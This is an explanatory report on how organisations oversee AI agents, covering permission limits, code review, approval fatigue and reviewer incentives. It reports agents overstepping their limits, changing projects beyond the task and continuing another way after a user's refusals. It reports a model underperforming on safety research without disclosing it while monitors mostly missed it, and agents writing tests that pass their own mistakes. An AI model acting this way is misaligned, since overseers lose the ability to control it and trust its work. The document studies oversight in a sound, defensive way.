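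Many organisations divide work into autonomy tiers, giving agents more freedom where the stakes are low. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey published in April, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and required human review for riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. For programmers, Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes one level where the agent is given a single bounded task, with a clear definition of when it is done, and a higher level where it pursues a goal more independently. Such tiers are a useful summary, but an agent may need a lot of freedom for one action and none for another.

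### A permission table for an accounts-payable agent

The table below combines these choices into one possible set of permissions for the finance department's invoice agent, described earlier. The limits are invented. The agent has its own identity in the accounting software and its own mailbox.

| Action | What the agent's account can do | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read new invoices | Read one shared invoice mailbox | No approval needed |
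| Look up orders and delivery records | Read them, but not edit them | No approval needed |
| Match an invoice to an order | Mark the invoice as matched | A written rule: same supplier, same items, price within 2% |
| Ask for missing documents | Send email from its own mailbox to addresses already on file | A second model checks each message; a clerk decides if it blocks one |
| Schedule a matched invoice | Add it to the next payment run | A written rule up to $2,000 each and $50,000 a day; a clerk above either limit |
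| Schedule an unmatched invoice | Submit it for approval | The budget holder |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Open a request, but not edit the details | A clerk, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file |
| Release a payment run | Nothing | A manager, using the manager's own login |
| Change its own instructions, permissions or logs | Nothing | The agent owner for instructions and permissions; nobody may edit the logs |

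Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $1,840 against an order for $1,800. The $40 difference exceeds the 2%, or $36, that the rule allows, so the software does not let the agent mark the invoice as matched. The agent writes to the budget holder, who remembers agreeing to a delivery charge and approves the invoice. The invoice then goes into the next payment run, which the manager releases.

If the same invoice lists a new bank account, the agent can only open a request to change the payment details. Even if a convincing email leads the model to treat the change as genuine, the agent's account cannot edit those details. The agent also cannot break the 2% rule if the accounting software applies it. If the rule exists only in the agent's written instructions, the agent can break it by misreading them.

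The daily cap matters because the manager may sign off a run without examining every payment. Under the cap, no more than $50,000 in payments can be added to the run each day without a person approving each one.

The organisation should not give the agent permission to release money, even with an approval request, because the request is only reliable if the software is set up correctly. In Anthropic's developer toolkit, for example, a developer can mark a custom tool as always requiring approval, but in some modes Claude Code can approve the call before the developer's approval step runs. If the agent's account cannot release payments, a wrong setting in the agent software will not allow it to.

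All of this fails if the agent uses the manager's login, because the accounting software would then let it edit bank details and release payments.

### How people decide what to allow

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

The respondents judged requests mainly by what the action could damage and whether it suited the task. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of access. More than 80% were more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and about as many when its access had clear limits. Fewer (57.0%) were more willing when they had good experience with the tool or trusted its vendor. 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files,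 and 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. One interviewee allowed deletions only reluctantly and preferred to do them personally, with backups.

Many respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or administrator rights on their computer (56.1%). An invoice agent cannot do its job without email, which is a good reason to give it a separate mailbox instead of an employee's.

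These answers are self-reported, and some are hard to reconcile. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

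Respondents also found it hard to keep up with the agent's reasoning. Coding agents can display a running account of what they are doing and why, but 42.1% of respondents sometimes read less of it or skipped it because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. They may still have checked the agent's work in other ways. Nearly three-quarters of the full sample manually reviewed the changes an agent had made, and someone who does that carefully may have little need to read the reasoning. But one interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing that the program ran and then shipping it.

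The interviews also show why a permission is a poor substitute for a clear instruction. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't include. Similarly, the invoice agent may write to any supplier on file, and its mailbox permissions don't stop it from promising early payment.

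A refusal can also be ambiguous. After another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, Codex stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. For example, a manager who stops an agent from emailing a supplier may want a better email, or may want no contact with that supplier during a dispute.

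The sample came from professional contacts and online communities, so it probably contains more people with strong opinions about agents than a random sample would. The respondents all worked with software. A finance clerk may find it harder than they did to judge a request about files or commands, but easier to judge one about invoices.

### Does more auto-approval mean less supervision?

Anthropic's autonomy study drew on usage records, so it avoids some of the problems of self-reporting. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

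Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because users who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. Users also push back when an agent shows them something more substantial than a single command, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some may only want a better draft, but they must have looked at the plan to know that.

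The rise in interruptions is still weaker evidence than it seems, because interruptions could rise even if people were stopping the agent less often overall. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once they switch to auto-approval, they have to interrupt it instead. Suppose users refuse each request with a probability of 3%, the average Anthropic later reported. With five requests per turn, about 14% of turns would contain a refusal, and four extra interruptions per 100 turns would not make up for losing those. With one request per turn, only 3% of turns would contain a refusal, and the extra interruptions would make up for the loss. Without knowing how many requests a typical turn contains, one cannot tell whether people step in more or less than before.

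Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were made to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product also required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may only have been changing a setting they disliked. Users who reached 750 sessions are also those who kept using the product, and someone whose agent had deleted their work might have stopped. Finally, these are averages for whole groups, so the experienced users who auto-approve may not be the same people as those who interrupt.

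Fewer human interventions do not necessarily mean worse oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which argues that agents' autonomy challenges traditional human oversight, describes oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and address their failures. By that standard, an intervention counts as oversight only if it responds to a failure, and an agent that fails less often should need fewer interventions.

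The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that both explanations are partly right. It found that 31.8% of respondents watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable, as a sensible manager would with a junior employee. Others stopped reading because they were tired or in a hurry. Both groups would show up as auto-approval in Anthropic's data, but an employer could tell them apart by checking whether people change their settings when the stakes change. Someone who auto-approves in a test folder but returns to manual approval for the live system is still supervising, while someone who auto-approves everywhere has probably stopped.

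Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It has a commercial interest in this, since interruptions make its product less useful, but the approval rates support the argument. Watching an agent and stepping in works best when people can undo its actions, as they often can with code. Anthropic expects the shift to this kind of supervision to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. It may not work at all for payments, because the money has gone by the time a manager interrupts the agent.

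## How do people review what agents produce?

An agent that stays within its permissions can still do bad work, so somebody has to check that work before the organisation relies on it. The best evidence on how people do this comes from software development, where people began using agents early and public records show who commented on each change.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 people who regularly used coding agents at work. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

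### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues use the term "a priori control" for anything a developer configures to limit the agent before giving it a task. One engineering manager, for example, kept a list of things the agent must never delete. In co-planning, the developer and the agent settle on an approach before the agent starts. One developer, unhappy with the plans an agent kept proposing, wrote the core of the code by hand to show it what to do.

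Real-time monitoring means following the agent's log or stated reasoning and stepping in when something goes wrong. One developer would stop a straying agent, rewrite the instruction and start again, because correcting it halfway had not worked. Developers most often discussed post hoc review, which means checking the finished work. One compared the old and new code file by file, starting with the most important parts. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues making decisions about the wider system relied on the developer to know exactly how the code worked.

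These developers mostly gave agents small, well-defined tasks, which took effort up front but made the results easier to check. Few of them monitored agents closely, since an agent often finished within a minute and there was little to watch. People who give agents longer tasks may behave differently. In the 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during the work, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many people probably do both, depending on the task.

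How thoroughly developers checked finished work depended on what it was for. One reviewed an agent's changes to an established product more strictly than a colleague's changes, while another let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Reviewing was hard partly because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how the code fitted together in order to change something as small as a font size. Corrections added work because an agent told to fix one fault might change something else, and the developer then had to read everything again.

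### Shortcuts and when they fail

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that made this workload manageable. They consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but did not measure how many faults reviewers miss when using each one.

Many developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This approach fails when the agent departs from the plan. One of the developers had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

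Developers also treated passed tests as proof of correct code. A test can only catch what its author thought to check, and the agent often writes the tests too. If a shop asks for free delivery on orders over $50 and the agent misreads this as $50 before discounts, it may write a test based on the same misreading, and the code will pass. One developer said that nobody would need to read the code if the tests fully captured what the product manager wanted. That is true, but somebody would then have to review the tests just as carefully.

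Another shortcut was to skim the names of new functions, the agent's summary or its diagram of its own code. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but not a wrong condition inside a function that looks reasonable. One developer checked that the work matched the agent's stated reasons. Another said such reasons were wrong about 10% of the time, and that the agent sounded just as confident when they were wrong.

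Developers trusted agents most in the areas they themselves knew least about. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Someone new to a language can miss a mistake that would be obvious to an expert. Another developer gave two agents the same instructions and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but both agents may have misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

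### One change from request to release

A firm can stop a bad code change at several points, and human review is only one of them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete set of these points. For example, a developer at Meta who wants to remove code that no longer does anything can give the job to RACER, the company's coding agent, which follows a "runbook" of instructions for one kind of change. A system called RADAR then decides whether a person must review the result.

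| Point | Who or what checks | What stops the change or sends it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Builds, tests and code analysis in a sandbox | An error, after which the agent tries again |
| Runbook's record | Written rules | Any incident in the past 60 days, many reversals or rejections, too short a record, a place on the blocklist or a full daily quota |
| Type of code | Written rules | Open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, or code that needs extra reviews |
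| Predicted risk | A model trained to predict incidents | A score above the permitted level |
| Content of the change | A language model that reads the code | Any sign of risk, or confidence below 8 out of 10 |
| Human review, if an earlier RADAR check failed | A colleague | A request for revisions, or rejection |
| Waiting period, if every RADAR check passed | Any reviewer who chooses to look | Rejection before the change goes in |
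| Gradual release | Engineers and monitoring software | Trouble among the first systems to receive the change |
| After release | Engineers and monitoring software | Signs of trouble, after which engineers can reverse the change and pause the automation |

If a change passes every RADAR check and nobody looks at it during the waiting period, it goes live without anyone having read it. The checks during and after release catch faults that cause visible trouble, such as a crash, but are much less likely to catch a slightly wrong calculation that nobody complains about.

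Many firms check agents' work only with tests and one human reviewer. If that reviewer treats passed tests as proof that the work is correct, the firm is relying on the tests alone while believing it has two checks.

### What code repositories show

Programmers usually propose a change through a pull request, which lets others inspect and discuss the code before somebody merges it into the shared version. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests made with and without AI in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They took the AI-assisted ones from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, and added 174,567 human-only ones from 2,134 of the same projects over the same period.

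The table shows the merged pull requests. "Newcomers" had no code of their own in the project just before its first AI-assisted pull request, and "leading contributors" were in the top half of those who had some. The "no feedback" column counts pull requests where nobody commented except the submitter and AI bots.

| Who made the pull request | Number merged | Average reviews | No feedback | Average time to merge |
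|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers without AI | 80,396 | 5.52 | 23% | 3.7 days |
| Newcomers with AI | 13,618 | 0.15 | 87% | 0.2 days |
| Leading contributors without AI | 54,261 | 4.98 | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Leading contributors with AI | 4,953 | 0.62 | 61% | 1.0 days |
| AI agents alone | 4,751 | 3.21 | 2% | 2.4 days |

Across all contributors, 79% of merged pull requests that a person made with AI received no outside feedback, compared with 19.8% of those made without AI. Gao and colleagues suggest that people used AI for "low-hanging fruit", but they did not analyse the tasks. Either easy changes or careless reviewers would explain both the speed and the lack of comments.

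Reviewers do not seem to have been careless in general, since they commented on almost all of the pull requests from agents working alone and merged only 55.3% of them. They may have been less careful when a request carried a human's name because they assumed that person had already checked the code. This would be reasonable if the person had, but the label "with AI" does not show whether they did. Gao and colleagues applied it to any request in the dataset that did not come from a bot account, so an agent could have written the whole change.

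Some of the newcomers may not have been outsiders. A developer who joined after the project's first AI-assisted pull request would count as a newcomer even after months of regular work, and so might a long-standing contributor who had switched usernames. Pull requests were merged about four hours after they were proposed, on average, with hardly any comments, which looks more like people merging their own work than maintainers approving changes from strangers. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and also found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a request was merged.

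A second analysis of AIDev suggests that differences in review come from the work rather than the reviewers. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-generated pull requests had no recorded review, and that most of the rest were reviewed only by AI. But in projects that had both AI-generated and human-written pull requests, they compared the AI-generated ones with a sample of human-written ones chosen to resemble them, and found that 71% of the AI-generated requests had a review, against 65% of the human-written ones. By their counts, a person helped review about 30% of the AI-generated requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

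The large gap that Gao and colleagues found therefore nearly disappears when the pull requests are more alike. This comparison combines requests from bots, which people discussed at length, with requests from people using AI, so reviewers could still be neglecting the latter. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-generated requests were commands to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones.

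AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Much of the checking may also happen before a pull request exists. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that only 44% of agent-produced code in one collection of coding sessions ended up in a saved change. Developers discarded or rewrote the rest, and pull request records would not show that work.

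Simpler work and earlier checking probably explain more of the missing reviews than carelessness does, but nobody has tested this properly. A good test would match changes by size and purpose, then count how many later needed repair.

### Review by a second agent

Firms increasingly have another agent review the code before a person does. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, verify their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the results. A person still decides whether to approve the code. According to Anthropic's documentation, a team can run the tool once when somebody opens a pull request, after every later revision, or only on request. Reviewing every revision costs the most, but a single review at the start misses any faults the coding agent introduces while responding to comments.

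After Anthropic adopted the tool internally, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. InfoQ (2026) adds that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. Both figures concern the comments the tool made, so they don't measure how many bugs it missed.

Researchers test review agents by giving them old changes that are known to contain a bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 such tasks from 98 open-source projects and did not tell the agents that there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of tasks, at about $3 per task. A model released five months earlier scored 47.7%, so today's figure is probably higher.

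Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half, so Yang and colleagues' statement that humans alone catch 50% describes how they built the test, not how good human reviewers are. More usefully, the agent found 64.2% of the bugs that the human reviewers had missed.

The same agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from a large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, and more required knowledge of the rest of the project. Large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of files were also harder to review. Some agents believed a misleading description of the change, much as people do when they take the plan as proof of the work. Human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs.

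*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The best systems it tested found about a third of the known defects in 174 tasks, but the strongest model tested was GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini, a small model tested in both studies, found about 44% of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' test and 34% in this one. This suggests that differences between the tests explain some of the gap and better models explain most of it. Pereira and colleagues also show why the share of comments rated useful is a poor measure of a reviewer. Judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

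*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents now review code at least as well as people and that keeping human review only creates a queue. Yang and colleagues' results support the first claim for severe bugs in open-source code. But an agent that misses more than a quarter of known bugs, and more in private code, is risky as the only reviewer, though useful for a first review. Pereira and colleagues advise teams not to let agents decide alone what to merge. Adding a second agent may not solve the problem, because it may miss the same bugs as the first, especially if both use the same model. When Yang and colleagues combined several agents, performance improved by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Prompting one agent to explore more improved performance by 5.8% and raised the cost by a tenth.

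### Review of a sample and review scaled to risk

A firm that can't have people read everything has to choose what they read, and one option is to choose at random. In the invoice example, the agent prepares 400 packets a day with four errors, and the manager checks 80. The sample has a 59% chance of including at least one of the four. If instead the agent misreads one supplier's format and gets 20 packets wrong, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and the manager can then look for the others. Sampling may work better for checking agents than for checking clerks, because an agent is more likely to repeat a mistake.

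An agent can make errors regularly and still produce a clean sample. If it gets 3.7% of packets wrong, a sample of 80 will contain no errors about one day in 20. All these figures assume that the manager recognises an error when they see it. The experts in the insurance deployment described earlier also read a random sample, but Pan and colleagues do not report how many faults they found.

The alternative is to send people the riskiest work, as Meta does. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. This is far better than chance, but the other 40% would be among the changes the model rated safer.

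The share of changes RADAR may approve depends on who or what wrote them. For agents with a good record on one narrow job, the safest half can qualify. For other AI tools the limit is the safest fifth, and for human authors it is usually the safest 5%. This resembles probation, except that the record belongs to a set of instructions, called a runbook, rather than a person. A runbook with a history of reversals can lose its higher limit while another that makes the same kind of change keeps it.

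RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR only approves changes that looked safe to begin with, so these numbers do not show that automated review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. Meta could test whether automated review is safer by sending a random share of the low-risk changes to human reviewers and comparing the results. Those reviewers would also catch some of the faults that the risk model underestimates.

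### Review outside software

There is much less evidence on review in finance, law and customer service. The earlier accounts of legal drafting, document approval, insurance requests and customer service report that people check the agent's work, but none gives the share of mistakes that reviewers caught.

The figures for code reviewers do not apply to these fields, because a contract has no test suite and a letter cannot be recalled once a client has received it. Reviewers in these fields probably take similar shortcuts, though. An accountant may trust a balanced total the way a programmer trusts a passed test, and a lawyer may skim a contract's headings and miss a changed liability limit.

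Confidentiality makes a public record like GitHub's unlikely in these fields, but firms often hold useful records of their own. A law firm can compare an agent's draft with the version the firm sent out, and a finance department can count the payments it had to reverse. Both checks would still miss faults that nobody noticed.

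## Do human checks catch the mistakes?

Researchers can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many get through. Few have tested people who supervise agents this way, but in those experiments people missed many of the planted mistakes.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US residents who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The agent dealt with email and a calendar, then a trip to the airport, then paperwork. The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

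Some participants had to approve or refuse every action. For others, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to them. The rest wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each, they decided whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask first or was not allowed to act.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
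|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had explicitly approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one.

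Participants also sometimes went against their earlier views. Before the simulated day, they had said how the agent should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve an action they had earlier said "never" to, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three that the task required. The participants still approved 46% of the overreach, so the mistakes got through at the human check. In Anthropic's own experiment, described earlier, testers also approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

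Some of these approvals were sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach only because nobody had asked for it. But with that call excluded, people still approved 32% of overreach requests when every action needed their approval, 40% when a model reviewed first and 61% when they had written rules.

The experiment compares whole designs, so it cannot show why people who wrote rules approved more. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between them and people who approved every action remained statistically reliable. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the original random sample gave much the same result. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people more relaxed.

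Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the session took about 11 minutes and the people who wrote rules got fewer requests than those who approved everything. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a manager learns little by asking staff whether they feel in control of an agent. The high approval rates are another reason to withhold any permission that the agent should never use.

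### Mistakes in work that looks finished

A fault in finished work may give no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a request at least draws attention to an action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

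These participants still checked the work, but some made only generic checks, others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. In an accounts department, a clerk who makes only a generic check, such as adding up an invoice, will miss wrong prices if the total is correct. A clerk who compares the prices with the order will find the difference, but may wrongly take it for a delivery charge.

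This makes activity a poor measure of oversight. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted mostly of replies such as "yes" and "no". A firm that counts reviewers' clicks, or how long they keep a document open, could record plenty of activity even when reviewers are checking very little.

Experts also miss planted errors, especially small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts said how far they agreed with an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. Automated monitors can miss poor work too. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on some safety research without disclosing this,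 and that the company's monitors mostly missed the problem.

### Why attention declines

People had trouble supervising automated systems long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. Researchers later found that reliable automation can make people complacent and leave them unsure what the system is doing. They also described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

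Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this history to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They note that the person who supervises an agent usually has their own work to finish. The agent keeps interrupting with requests, most of them harmless, and the person pays less attention after approving many similar ones (approval fatigue). The agent also produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the person falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. Because the agent now does the work, the person gets less practice at it and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it.

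If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train agents, the training may reward whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then find it even harder to notice problems.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, people who use agents reported approving requests they had not read. The evidence that people lose skills comes largely from other uses of AI, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback through training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and do not demonstrate it in a working product.

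One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users evaluate a page, whereas agent users have to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow the same people for months or years could show whether it happens.

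Approval fatigue can also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request contained too little information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in that file. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often approval requests prevent harm.

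People can also trust machines too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which an AI tool was better than about three-quarters of them. Those who could use the tool did no better on average than those who could not, and they tended to give its predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore be sceptical of a machine and still not check its work carefully.

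### Do people check less because they have learned to trust the agent?

A reviewer who approves more and comments less over time may have grown careless, or may have learned what the agent does well. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of each in 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes on GitHub. Over about seven months in 2025, they followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these changes.

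These people approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation. They argue that people who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more of the work but inspect it just as closely. This is not convincing, because justified trust lets people safely check less. Comments are also an imperfect measure of effort, since a reviewer may read good code closely and have no comments. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved. If it did, approving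 more of it was reasonable.

Staff can learn a lot about an agent from early approvals, provided they check the work before approving it. A clerk who properly checks the first few hundred invoices an agent processes will find out which suppliers' formats it misreads. This is a good reason for a firm to start with many approval requests, even if it intends to reduce them later.

People may also draw conclusions from too few checks. If *k* carefully checked results contain no errors, then with 95% confidence the true error rate is below roughly 3/*k*, provided the results are typical of the agent's work. Twenty clean results therefore rule out only error rates above about 14%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer must check 352 drafts and find no errors to show that an agent makes errors in fewer than 0.85% of its drafts. Checking that many packets from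 the invoice agent described earlier would take nearly 18 hours at three minutes each, and the organisation would have to start again if it switched to a new model.

Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer, in this case an AI model, trusts the work too much. The reviewer checked briefs each containing nine figures from company filings. When it knew the true error rate of the model that had drafted them, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. People may respond differently, but a firm that repeats a vendor's accuracy figure to its reviewers should check that it holds for the firm's own work.

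### The incentive to look for rare errors

Even a reviewer who knows exactly how reliable an agent is may have little reason to check it. Suppose that checking one item costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort, that errors occur at rate *e*, and that the reviewer gets a reward *B* for each error caught. If a check always finds the error, its expected reward is *e* × *B*, so checking pays only when

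*eB* ≥ *c*

If a check costs the reviewer $5 (*c*), the reward for catching an error (*B*) must be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile when one item in ten is wrong. When one item in 200 is wrong, it must be at least $1,000. These figures double if a check finds only half of the errors. Praise or a good appraisal can count as part of the reward, but few employers offer anything worth $1,000 for spotting a wrong invoice.

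The firm can use the same calculation to decide whether a check is worthwhile, replacing *B* with the loss from an uncaught error. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $5 check is worth making only if an error costs the firm at least $1,000. If the error is a $40 overcharge, a reviewer who skips the check saves the firm money. The firm's and the reviewer's interests conflict when errors are rare but expensive, because the firm then wants a careful check and the reviewer gains almost nothing from making one.

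*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who must weigh the AI's better-aligned choices against the need to motivate an employee to make an effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School later analysed the pay needed to keep people checking consistently. It rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

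Bastani and Cachon's model assumes that AI fails rarely and unpredictably, and that checking takes effort that an employer usually cannot observe. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives their result as a special case of a more general theorem. In this version, the employer sees only whether the finished work is correct, and pays accordingly. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, an employee who submits its output unread is still right with probability 1 − *p*. Checking therefore earns the employee extra pay only in the rare cases where the AI was wrong.

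This makes checking much more expensive than it would be with a reward for each error caught. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $1,000 reward for each caught error averages $5 per item, because the employer pays it only once in 200 items. If the employer instead pays for each correct item, the payment must still be at least $1,000 to make the $5 check worthwhile, but the employer pays it almost every time because almost every item is correct. Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay under such schemes must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for overall accuracy, do not solve the problem as long as they depend only on the accuracy of the finished work. The minimum pay they prove necessary then grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*, but still without limit.

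An employer who can compare the agent's draft with the reviewer's correction could instead pay reviewers for the errors they catch. Someone would have to confirm that the draft was wrong and the correction right, and a large bonus might tempt reviewers to dispute correct work.

These proofs assume that reviewers are rational, know the error rate and dislike effort, and they don't measure how employees actually behave. Many reviewers take pride in their work or worry about being blamed for mistakes, and either could keep them checking when pay alone would not. Wharton's summary says that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but it gives no data on how much they help.

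According to the summary, a firm facing this paradox may rationally delay using better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. An invoice agent that fails only on handwritten invoices is easier to supervise than one that makes the same number of errors at random, because the clerk knows which invoices to check.

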